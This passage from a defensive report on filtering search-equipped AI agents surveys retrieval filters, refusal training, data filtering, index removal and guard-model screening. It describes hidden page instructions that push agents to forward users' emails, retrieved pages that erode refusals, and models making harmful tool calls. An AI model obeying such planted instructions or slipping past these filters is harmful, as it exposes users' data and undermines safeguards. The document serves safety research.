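The harm rate on requests where the model made no call is a poor guide to r. Mistral-Nemo answered about 7% of those requests harmfully, but there were only about 30 of them, and it may have made no call because it was already inclined to refuse. It was willing to act on the other requests, so r is probably higher than 7%.

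In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If blocking the page returned the models to their behaviour without one, a perfect filter would remove 18.4 of those 47.1 points, or 39% of the harm. Replacing the relevant pages with irrelevant ones had roughly that effect on the average harm score. A developer can measure r directly by making the tool return nothing for every harmful request and scoring the answers.

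### What changes the number of harmful calls

Developers can also reduce the harm that follows from tool calls by making the model less willing to call the tool. To find out what affects this decision, Nawal and colleagues divided 147 of the requests into a topic, a requested operation and a limiting detail. In a request to explain step by step how to produce a controlled substance, the substance is the topic and explaining how to produce it is the operation. On average, replacing the operation with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the call rate by 19 percentage points, while replacing the topic raised it by 8 points and replacing the detail raised it by 7.

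When the researchers kept the topic and the page but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models called the tool on at least 99.7% of requests. The models seem to respond mainly to what the user wants done, which a filter cannot determine from the page alone. The rewritten requests also differed in wording and in how practical they were, so the 19 points do not measure only sensitivity to harmful intent.

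Models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of harmful calls. The rate was 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo and 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A request refused in this way still counts towards harm after a call if the model goes on to use the page.

A safety warning to the model, combined with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, lowered the average harmful call rate across six models from 57.4% to 43.2%, though Qwen's rate rose slightly.

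Refusal training had larger but erratic effects. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | After | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
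| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training the first three models to refuse in words clearly carried over to their tool calls. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers used one training recipe and one run per model, so a better recipe might avoid these failures. They also counted calls in this test, not harmful answers. Fewer calls leave less harm for a retrieval filter to remove, but Mistral-7B's results before training show that a model that rarely calls the tool can still do a great deal of harm.

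### Taking the knowledge out of the model

To reduce harm from what a model has memorized, a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and control access to it elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, shows both the benefits and the limits of training models on filtered data. In one test that did not let the models compare answer options, they scored no better than chance on questions about biological threats.

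The researchers then tested how such a model does when given the missing text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, but also had the abstract in the open-book version, as it might after a search. The filtered models did well on the open-book test.

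Filtering had removed the facts, but the model could still find a stated fact in a paragraph because it had learned scientific English from other subjects. The questions were easy by design, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine ten papers into a working procedure. That may require background knowledge that no single passage supplies.

Adding *circuit breaking*, the safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, made the filtered models resist answering even when the abstract contained the answer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking used on its own, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. The combined attack that defeated every version requires the model's weights, which users of a hosted agent normally don't have.

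Filtering the training data makes a retrieval filter more useful. It reduces the harm a model can do without a retrieval call, and it should also reduce r, because a model that never learned a fact can't supply it when the filter blocks the page. A retrieval filter also makes filtering the training data more useful, since an agent with unrestricted search can look up what it didn't learn in training.

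The approach suits precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer, and they suspect that tendencies such as abusiveness don't depend on specific facts. For example, a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write a threatening letter.

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier AI companies already use basic data filtering for safety. That filtering can be fairly limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves harm-specific detection for future work.

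Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing a subject during training as well as filtering it out. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training text as a model trained with filtering alone. The method makes the knowledge harder to train back into the model, but this isn't evidence that the model would be unable to use a retrieved page.

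### Opening the knowledge to some users

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness if anyone can download the model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could be useful in a hosted one. The provider could put dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. The model could then fully answer a vaccine researcher's question but would lack the information to answer an anonymous user. The provider could use the credentials Wybitul describes to decide whom to trust.

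O'Brien and colleagues raise this idea in a footnote but did not build it. The same papers may be on the open web, in which case the agent's ordinary search would bypass the database. Circuit breaking would also stop the model from using the database for the researcher, so the provider would have to leave it off for trusted users.

Other researchers are trying to move factual knowledge of all kinds out of the model. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks up facts about people, places and other entities in an external database. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to free-form text in *Co-LMLM*. Training does not reward their model for predicting the words that state a fact, so it does little to make the model memorise them. The model learns when to request a fact, and the software inserts the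 best match from the database into the text. A developer could withdraw a fact by deleting its entry, although copies might remain under other wordings. The models have only 135 million and 360 million parameters, and the experiments tested accuracy, not dangerous knowledge.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build access control into the model by adding a small module to each layer of the network for each restricted subject. During training, text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network, so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The provider can then switch the module off for users who don't need it. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 combinations of permitted subjects, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each.

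They tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off restricted the chosen subjects about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and did better when only half the training text had labels. To measure how much of a restricted subject remained, the researchers found the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject equally well. That point was 60% of the way through training for the modular model and 85% for data filtering, where a lower figure means less of the subject remained. Part of the score reflects general skill with language, so the 60% is not all knowledge of the restricted subject.

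The modular approach closely matched data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this continues at the scale of frontier models, or whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. They tested whether further training could restore the knowledge, using about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. An earlier paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), favours this family of methods for a similar reason: developers struggle to label enormous collections of text accurately.

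Modules control what the model can recall. A gated database controls what it can look up, and is easier to correct because the provider can add or delete a document without retraining. A module's advantage is that it can hold skills as well as facts. But switching it off wouldn't necessarily stop the model from using a virology paper that the agent has retrieved, and the experiments did not test this.

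Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removing the knowledge because they think a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material it must refuse. Their method teaches the model to give the dangerous answer when a special marker is present and to refuse the same question when it is absent. The provider never inserts the marker for public users. In a test with free-form answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. A model with standard refusal training refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions and 48.2% of the virology questions.

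In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the dangerous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). This is a drawback of filtering. A model trained on little virology might be worse at telling a dangerous request from a student's question, and it would still need to do so when a search retrieves the text that was filtered out of its training data. However, Lee and colleagues' model retains all the knowledge an attacker wants, and their method assumes that the attacker never gets the weights.

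### Whether the user could search without the agent

O'Brien and colleagues object that if an agent can find a dangerous page with a search tool, the user could probably find it with the same tool, so the model may add little. This objection applies to any filter on an agent's search results.

Researchers can measure how much a language model helps by comparing people who have only the internet with people who also have the model. They call the difference *uplift*. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define it as how much better a non-expert can plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than with public tools alone. They expect uplift to come from help with turning scattered information into a coherent plan.

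The early results supported the objection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild gain over using the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND, using models from the summer of 2023, that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without them.

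Newer models helped much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts using the internet on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which group they were in, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary search is just as good.

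The advantage was much smaller in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the language-model group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

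Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans using either a model or a search engine, then compared the plans. Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. Good instructions therefore don't always make a plan more likely to work.

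The trials suggest that the objection is overstated for planning and analysis but has some merit for physical work. The two biology trials used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind today's agents, so the results may understate how much an agent can now help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also argues that planning and tool use can make a system more capable than the model alone. One of its examples is CRISPR-GPT, a system of several agents that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

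How much a filter helps depends on what the agent contributes. An agent may find a page that the user would have missed because he didn't know the technical terms, and removing the page from the agent's results would take away that help. The agent may also combine several pages, each harmless and useful to other people. A filter that checks one page at a time would be unlikely to block any of them. If the agent mainly explains what a page says, a user can find the page with a browser and paste it into the conversation, bypassing the retrieval filter.

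Hong and colleagues' trial suggests where language models helped. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Designing DNA fragments was harder, because the models often produced incorrect sequences. The language-model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

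None of these trials included a group whose agent had filtered search, so they cannot show how much of the uplift came from retrieved pages and how much from the model's own knowledge. To determine the value of a filter, a trial would have to compare people using the same agent with and without the filter, and include a group using an ordinary search engine.

The objection also applies only to users who are looking for harmful material. The mother who asks about her baby's cough isn't looking for the page that recommends honey, so her ability to search elsewhere is no reason to leave it in the agent's results. The hidden instruction to forward emails on the hotel's page works only on an AI system that reads it, so a person reading the page in a browser couldn't cause the same harm by accident.

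## Removing, demoting or selecting pages in the index

The surest way to keep a page from an agent is to leave it out of the index, because then no query can return it. Search engines can also take milder measures, such as ranking a page lower, hiding it from some users, or showing a warning without changing the page's rank. Measures that work by influencing a human searcher may have no effect on an agent.

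The UK's Online Safety Act requires search services to protect users from illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of measures that satisfy the law. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) cover removal, demotion, warnings, helpline boxes and search suggestions. The June 2026 version is a draft with amendments that were not yet in force. A service may comply in other ways, but it must keep a record of what it did instead.

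### Removal by address and by file

Child abuse imagery is the clearest case for removal, because it is harmful however anyone uses it. Ofcom recommends that every general search service obtain a list of web addresses from a body with expertise in identifying this material, and keep the listed pages out of results for UK users. An entry can cover one page, or a whole domain if the domain consists entirely or mostly of such material. The body that supplies the list should check each address before adding it, review the list regularly and protect it from unauthorised access. When an address comes off the list, the search service should normally restore the page quickly.

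An address list misses copies of a picture posted elsewhere. Software can find these copies by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from each file's contents. Cryptographic hashes match only if the files are identical, so resizing a picture prevents a match. Perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike, so they catch altered copies but can also match a harmless picture.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (May 2026) proposed hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. The measure applies to general search services with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. If a picture matches an unverified hash that has never produced a match before, the service should review the picture before acting. It should also check at least every six months that it has the right balance between missed images and false matches.

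Hashes are much less useful for text. Anyone can reword a dangerous procedure or a hidden instruction to an AI system, and changing one comma gives the page a new cryptographic hash. To remove harmful text, an index operator therefore has to list page addresses or use software that classifies pages by their content.

The best-known evidence on the effect of removal comes from *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015). In 2013, Google and Microsoft removed child sexual abuse material from their indexes, filtered the results of related queries and began to show warnings. Steel used Google's public data from January 2011 to August 2014 to track searches for 72 English terms closely associated with abuse material and 100 terms for adult pornography. Searches for the abuse terms fell by 67%, while the adult searches held steady. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that took no similar measures,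 searches for the abuse terms did not change, so there was no sign that people had moved there.

It is hard to say how much of this large fall came from removal. The fall began in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly called on both companies to act, but they did not announce their measures until November. The Next Web (2013) reported that Google had spent the previous three months developing the technology and had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 queries. Publicity and fear of detection may explain part of the fall. Steel also could not rule out that people had moved to file-sharing or anonymous networks. He counted searches, not the material people found, so the 67% does not measure how much the filters let through.

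### Removal on legal request

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, protects an online service from liability if it promptly takes down material after a copyright holder complains. Lumen, a public archive of such complaints, received more than 108 million individual requests over six months of 2013. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) worked with a team of law students to examine a random sample of 1,826 of these requests by hand.

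They found substantive problems in 28.4% of the requests. About one in 25 plainly targeted the wrong material, which amounts to some 4.5 million requests across the archive. For example, the British music industry body BPI asked Google to remove a song by Usher, but the address it gave led to a film called *House of Usher*. Other requests failed to identify the work or pointed to sites that had already closed. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the US exception that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism.

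A separate sample covered Google Image Search, where most requests came from individuals and small businesses instead of automated systems. Of these requests, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person sent more than half the requests in the sample, but without hers the share was still 36.8%.

A blog at Nova Southeastern University objected that the press had applied the figure of nearly 30% to all takedown requests, although the archive consists mostly of complaints to Google. The objection is fair, and Urban and colleagues gave the same warning because Google received 99.4% of the notices they studied. Other limitations probably made the error rate look too low. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not inspect the material, often because it was gone, and they assumed the request was valid unless they had evidence against it. Google also withheld some of the requests it had rejected.

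A questionable request may still be justified, or the search engine may refuse it. But refusals seem to be rare. In an article published by the American Bar Association, Google put its approval rate for complaints about web search at more than 97%. If that rate applied to the sample, and all the refused requests were questionable, about 25 in every 100 requests would still be questionable and granted. This is a rough estimate, because the approval rate may cover a different period from the sample.

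The article also describes a physician who claimed copyright in his signature to try to get a document about the suspension of his medical licence removed. If Google had removed it, an agent checking his record might have missed the suspension, and the patient who asked the agent would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The EU's Court of Justice recognised in 2014 that people have a right under privacy law to ask a search engine to delist certain pages about them. The delisting applies only to searches for the person's name. The page stays in the index, so an agent that tries other queries on the subject may still find it.

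An agent that uses a commercial search index probably inherits these legal removals, but they are a poor substitute for a safety filter. More than two-thirds of the copyright requests in the main sample concerned sites for finding files to download. Dangerous advice, such as dangerous advice about honey, is not grounds for a copyright complaint.

### When one list fails everywhere

An error in the list used for filtering can affect every page at once, while a mistaken individual removal affects only one. On 31 January 2009, Google put the warning "This site may harm your computer" beside nearly every search result worldwide, and clicking on a result led to an error message. The warning was meant for sites known to install malicious software. According to Gaither (2009), in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*, an employee updating the list of dangerous sites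 had entered a single slash, which the software read as matching every web address.

Gaither said the fault lasted 55 minutes, while Martin (2009), in *Google confesses to human error*, said it lasted about 40. Google apologised and promised stronger checks on the file.

People noticed the fault quickly because they could see the warnings were absurd, but an agent's users might not notice a similar one. If the search tool silently drops every flagged page, the agent gets no results and may answer from its training, and the user could assume the answer was researched. The tool should therefore return a distinct error when a filter has removed every result, so that the agent doesn't treat the lack of results as evidence that no relevant page exists.

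The operator can also test each new version of a blocklist before using it, by running it against a few thousand pages that should never be blocked, such as the front pages of hospitals and government departments. This would have exposed the stray slash within seconds. For an allowlist, the operator should test against pages that the list must keep out, because the same slash would admit every site.

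### Measures aimed at the searcher

Google SafeSearch is an optional filter on explicit results, including nudity and gore, with three settings. "Filter" blocks all the explicit results it detects and is the default when Google's systems indicate that the user may be under 18. "Blur", the default for everyone else, blurs explicit images but can still show explicit text and links. The third setting turns the filter off. A parent, school or network administrator can lock the setting.

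Google SafeSearch's blur setting protects a person looking at the screen but doesn't remove the text that a language model reads. To protect an agent, a developer would need the equivalent of the "Filter" setting and would need to confirm that the agent's search service applies it. SafeSearch works only on Google Search, not on other search engines or on pages that the agent opens directly. It also isn't designed to remove false medical advice or hidden instructions.

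Search engines also try to influence people with boxes above the results. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Google showed its warning about child abuse material for an average of 20 million queries a month, including some from people looking for news. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, studied a change to the warning's wording. The old box mainly told people how to report the material, while the new one warned them of the consequences and offered confidential help.

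The researchers, several of whom work at Google, compared nine countries that received the new box with five that had no box. They measured whether a person made another such query in the same session. After the change, the share who did was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison countries, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. When they used only European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points. They had to abandon a third comparison, between languages within the same countries, because the two groups were already following different trends before the change.

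Only 0.73% of sessions with the new box included a click on an offer of help. The study compared two boxes, so it doesn't show how much either achieves compared with no box. Still, a reduction of 3.8 points from new wording alone is worthwhile at this scale.

The evidence for suicide helpline notices is weaker. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed suicide-related Google and Bing searches from Hong Kong, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Among people who clicked on a helpline notice, 38.6% searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be chance. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google showed notices and Bing did not, but later searches did not differ detectably between the two. Some people may have phoned the number without clicking, which the search data would not show.

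The pages in the results seemed to matter more than the notice. When Bing displayed a larger share of pages that discouraged suicide, people were more likely to search later for help with prevention. This is a correlation, but it suggests that better results may help more than a notice above harmful ones. Results also varied by place. Taiwan had the worst balance of the four places, with 13.8% of the pages Bing displayed encouraging suicide or giving methods and only 15.0% discouraging it. An agent that searches in several languages may find that the quality of its results varies in the same way.

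Ofcom recommends that large general search services show a 24-hour helpline for both general queries about suicide and queries about methods. It also recommends that users be able to report a search suggestion that leads towards serious illegal content, and that the service stop offering the suggestion if the risk is clear.

An agent writes its own queries, so suppressing search suggestions doesn't affect it. It may not receive a helpline box either, if its search tool returns only titles, addresses and extracts. A developer who wants the user to see a helpline has to build it into the agent. The check for whether to show it should run on the user's message, because the agent's shortened query may leave out the words that showed the person was in danger. For example, the agent could turn "I can't go on, how many of these tablets is too many?" into a query about the maximum dose of a drug.

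### Why demotion may fail against an agent

Demotion is useful with human searchers because most of them look at only the first few results. Search engines demote spam and pirated material, among other things. Ofcom accepts demotion as an alternative to removal for most kinds of illegal content, though not for pages on the lists of child abuse material. When choosing between the two, a service should consider how much illegal content the site holds, what lawful material searchers would lose, and how severe the harm could be. A site devoted to fraud would warrant complete removal, but a forum with three illegal posts among thousands of ordinary ones might warrant only a lower rank or the removal of those three pages.

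The code also says that a service need not rank illegal content below other results if the query is so specific that the illegal content is the most relevant match. This exception is important for agents because they may write a dozen precise queries on the same subject, and one of them may bring the demoted page back to the top, whereas a person who types two vague words will usually get something else first.

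Suppose a search engine moves a harmful page from third place to thirtieth. If the agent's tool returns five results, the agent no longer receives the page for that query. If the tool returns fifty and puts them all into the model's context, the model still receives the page, only lower in the list.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how much that order matters. They built small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could know the answers from training. The first page of results held one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The agent had three tool calls, so after one search it could open at most two documents. In a second arrangement, the model did no searching because the researchers gave it the full text of all the evidence at the start.

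The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often six of the ten models adopted the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first.

| Model | Limited search | All the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 |

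When the models had all the evidence, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. This supports the suspicion that demoting pages does little against an agent that reads everything. When search was limited, order had a detectable effect on nine models, so demotion could still influence an agent that opens only a few pages. Order had a small effect on GLM-5, but that model declined to choose an answer in 89% of the trials, so the result is not a sign of good judgement.

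Document order affected the models differently. With the wrong document first, Opus 5 opened the correct document in just 58 of 200 trials, and it adopted the wrong answer only in trials where it had not opened the correct document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 trials but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. The scoring may overstate such cases somewhat, because it counted any incorrect answer that mentioned the wrong candidate.

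The two arrangements differed in more than the amount of reading. Searching models saw short extracts first and had to use a call to open a document, and in the full-evidence version the researchers shuffled the remaining documents. Most documents were under 20 words long. Xiao and Yu moved a document by a place or two near the top of a page, so their results do not show what would happen to one buried among fifty long articles.

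Two other papers differ on how much position influences models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when items appeared in random order, position influenced most language models only slightly, and less than it influenced people. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that agents rely too heavily on the top result and don't look for confirmation elsewhere. Both are plausible given the controlled results above, depending on how much the agent reads.

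Demotion also works better against some kinds of harm than others. The mother asking about her baby's cough may be reasonably safe if her agent reads fifty pages and one recommends honey, because the others can contradict it. But a hidden instruction to forward her emails can do harm if the agent reads it once, however many harmless pages it also reads. Pages that weaken refusal are closer to the second case, since a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in Yu and colleagues' experiment with Llama. A developer should therefore remove pages with hidden instructions and use demotion mainly for poor information that better pages can correct.

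### Choosing what goes in

A developer can also build a *curated corpus*, which includes only approved sources, instead of filtering the open web as these other measures do. An unknown page is excluded until a person or a rule approves it, so a new scam site cannot get in merely because no blocklist includes it yet.

What is lost depends on the subject, as these examples show.

| Subject | What a curated corpus might hold | What a user might miss |
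|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Journal articles and clinical guidelines | Yesterday's recall of a cough syrup, a local clinic's opening hours, patients' accounts of living with a disease |
| Law | Statutes and court judgments | A tenants' group's plain guide to eviction, news of a bill not yet passed |
| Education | Textbooks and sites that teachers have approved | Local history, subjects that the selectors thought too controversial |

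The curator's schedule determines how current a corpus is. With monthly updates, a safety warning could be missing for most of a month, whereas an open index might pick it up within hours. The corpus also reflects the curator's judgement, so Ofcom's standards for blocklist suppliers would suit curators too: relevant expertise, checks before adding an entry, regular review, and no clear discrimination against protected groups.

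*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what curation keeps out. It studies agents that search the web while answering test questions. Developers use these tests to measure reasoning, but many of the questions are online with their answers, so an agent can look the answers up. The researchers checked whether three commercial agents had visited such pages while answering the first 100 questions of MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams.

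| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct with search | Correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Valyu found no leaks because it appears to search restricted or curated sources, such as the medical database PubMed, instead of the general web. Step's rate may be low because its search service focuses more on Chinese pages. Finding no leaks in 100 questions is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since a service that leaked on 3% of questions would still show no leaks in 100 about one time in 20.

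Valyu did badly on PubMedQA, however, with a leakage rate of 78%. PubMedQA takes its questions from articles in PubMed, and Valyu's collection included those articles, although it had excluded the exam-preparation sites that hold MedQA answers. Similarly, a medical corpus limited to reputable sources could exclude a blog that recommends honey for infants but still include a research paper with dangerous details about a virus. Developers therefore have to check sources for the particular harm they want to prevent, even when the sources are reputable.

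Valyu scored 12 points below Gemini, but that gap does not measure the effect of curation, because the two agents use different models and Gemini scored 97% without any search. Gemini reached the leaked answers to 60 questions, yet it scored only 2 points higher with search than without, so an agent can be exposed to leaked answers without benefiting much from them.

The study also indicates that removing pages by address can be crude. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues flagged web addresses that looked likely to lead to test material, such as those of data-sharing and exam sites. An open model, Tongyi Deep Research, encountered flagged addresses on 401 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, but the researchers found a page containing the answer for only 34 of them. A filter that blocked every flagged address would have interfered with about 12 questions for each one that leaked. On MedMCQA,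 an older test whose answers are widely copied online, 507 of 1,556 flagged questions leaked, or about one in three. The same address patterns were far more accurate on MedMCQA because leaks were more common there.

A clean collection does not fix the agent's own behaviour either. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, limiting the search to Wikipedia instead of the open web restored almost none of the models' lost refusals.

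## Screening queries and documents at the retriever

A developer whose agent searches the open web rarely controls the search index, so removing or demoting a bad page is up to the search company. But the developer does control the traffic between the agent and the search service, and can use a guard model to check outgoing queries or returned documents.

A man who wants to read his former partner's messages without her noticing is hard to catch by screening queries and documents. His agent might shorten the request to "recover messaging account lost phone", and the search might return three ordinary help pages. A woman who really has lost her phone could send the same query and get the same pages.

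### Four designs

In *query screening*, a guard model labels each query before the search runs, and the tool layer drops those labelled unsafe. The guard model would probably pass this query, because the agent has left out both the former partner and the secrecy. It would have more information if the agent had copied the man's own words. A blocked query retrieves nothing, so the agent has to try another query, answer from parametric knowledge or stop.

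In *document screening*, the guard model labels each retrieved page, and the tool layer removes the unsafe ones before their text reaches the agent. The help pages would pass because they are harmless in themselves. A page selling hidden monitoring software to jealous partners might be removed, whatever the query was.

In *joint judging*, the guard model receives the request and the page together. If the developer includes the user's own words and not just the agent's query, the guard model can give the man and the woman different verdicts on the same page.

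The remaining design uses the retriever as the classifier. Many retrievers compare texts by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025), in *RAR*, propose adding *marker documents* to the index, which describe harmful intentions and carry a label the software can check. One marker might describe somebody secretly reading a partner's messages. It doesn't need to explain how to do this, but it must resemble harmful requests closely enough that the retriever returns it for them. The software then rejects the query under a simple rule, for example if markers make up a certain share of the results or if one ranks near the top.

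Marker documents depend on the wording of the query, so they have the same difficulty as query screening when the agent omits the man's purpose. They also require an index that the developer can add to. If the agent uses a commercial web search, the software would need to search a small private index of markers alongside the web.

The designs differ in how much work they add and in what happens when a check breaks down. A guard model can time out or return an unusable reply, so the developer must decide in advance whether the software then lets the material through (*failing open*) or blocks it (*failing closed*).

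| Design | Extra work for a search that returns three pages | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query screening | One guard-model call on a short text | The search runs unchecked | The agent loses all three pages |
| Document screening | Three calls on long texts | Unchecked pages reach the agent | The agent loses only the pages whose checks failed |
| Joint judging | Three calls on long texts, each with the request | Unchecked pages reach the agent | The agent loses only the pages whose checks failed |
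| Marker documents | None beyond the search, but somebody must write and update the markers | If the markers go missing, harmful queries pass with no error | Possible only if the software regularly confirms that a test query still finds its marker |

The filter for planted documents in *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) is designed to fail open, meaning it keeps a document whenever its language-model check does not complete. This keeps the agent useful during an outage, but it gives an attacker a reason to write pages that make the check fail, such as pages too long for the guard model. Failing closed is easier to justify for single documents than for queries, because an agent that loses one document usually has others to work from.

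### How well marker documents work

Buonocore and Parimbelli tested their design on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions in 98 subtopics. An uncensored language model wrote a marker for each subtopic, and the researchers added harmless documents to make the collection more realistic. They held back a tenth of each subtopic for the test. They compared the markers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals and the guard model Llama Guard 3.

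| Method | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Marker documents | 88.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals | 69.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 2.2% |
| Marker documents, then Claude | 90.8% | 28.1% |

Putting the markers in front of Claude blocked another 21.4% of harmful questions, but also another 21.4% of harmless ones. That is a poor tradeoff for most services, because they receive far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Buonocore and Parimbelli note that they set strict thresholds and that a developer can loosen them, though doing so would also block fewer harmful questions.

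The result may also overstate how well the markers work, because the researchers had written one for every subtopic in the test. A new kind of harmful request would have no marker until somebody wrote one. But markers have two advantages over a guard model that gives only a verdict. A moderator who hears of a new scam can add a marker the same day without retraining anything, and can trace each rejection to the document that caused it.

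### Filters compared with training

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of filtering with safety training. It tested two small open models on three sets of harmful requests: 919 from the Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark, 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 jailbreaks from WildTeaming. Both filters used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the guard model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the three sets.

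| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 45.9% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
| Search agent alone | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.7% |
| Agent with query filter | 43.5% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| Agent with document filter | 45.4% | 22.2% | 33.8% |
| SafeSearch training method | 20.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 14.6% | 16.3% |

COMPASS, the researchers' own training method, explores many sequences of queries, extracts and answers that an agent might produce for a harmful request, while another model scores how far each step advances the harmful aim. When a sequence goes wrong, COMPASS finds the first risky step, has the original model write a safer replacement, and trains the agent to prefer it. The SafeSearch training method, by contrast, rewards only safe queries and safe final answers.

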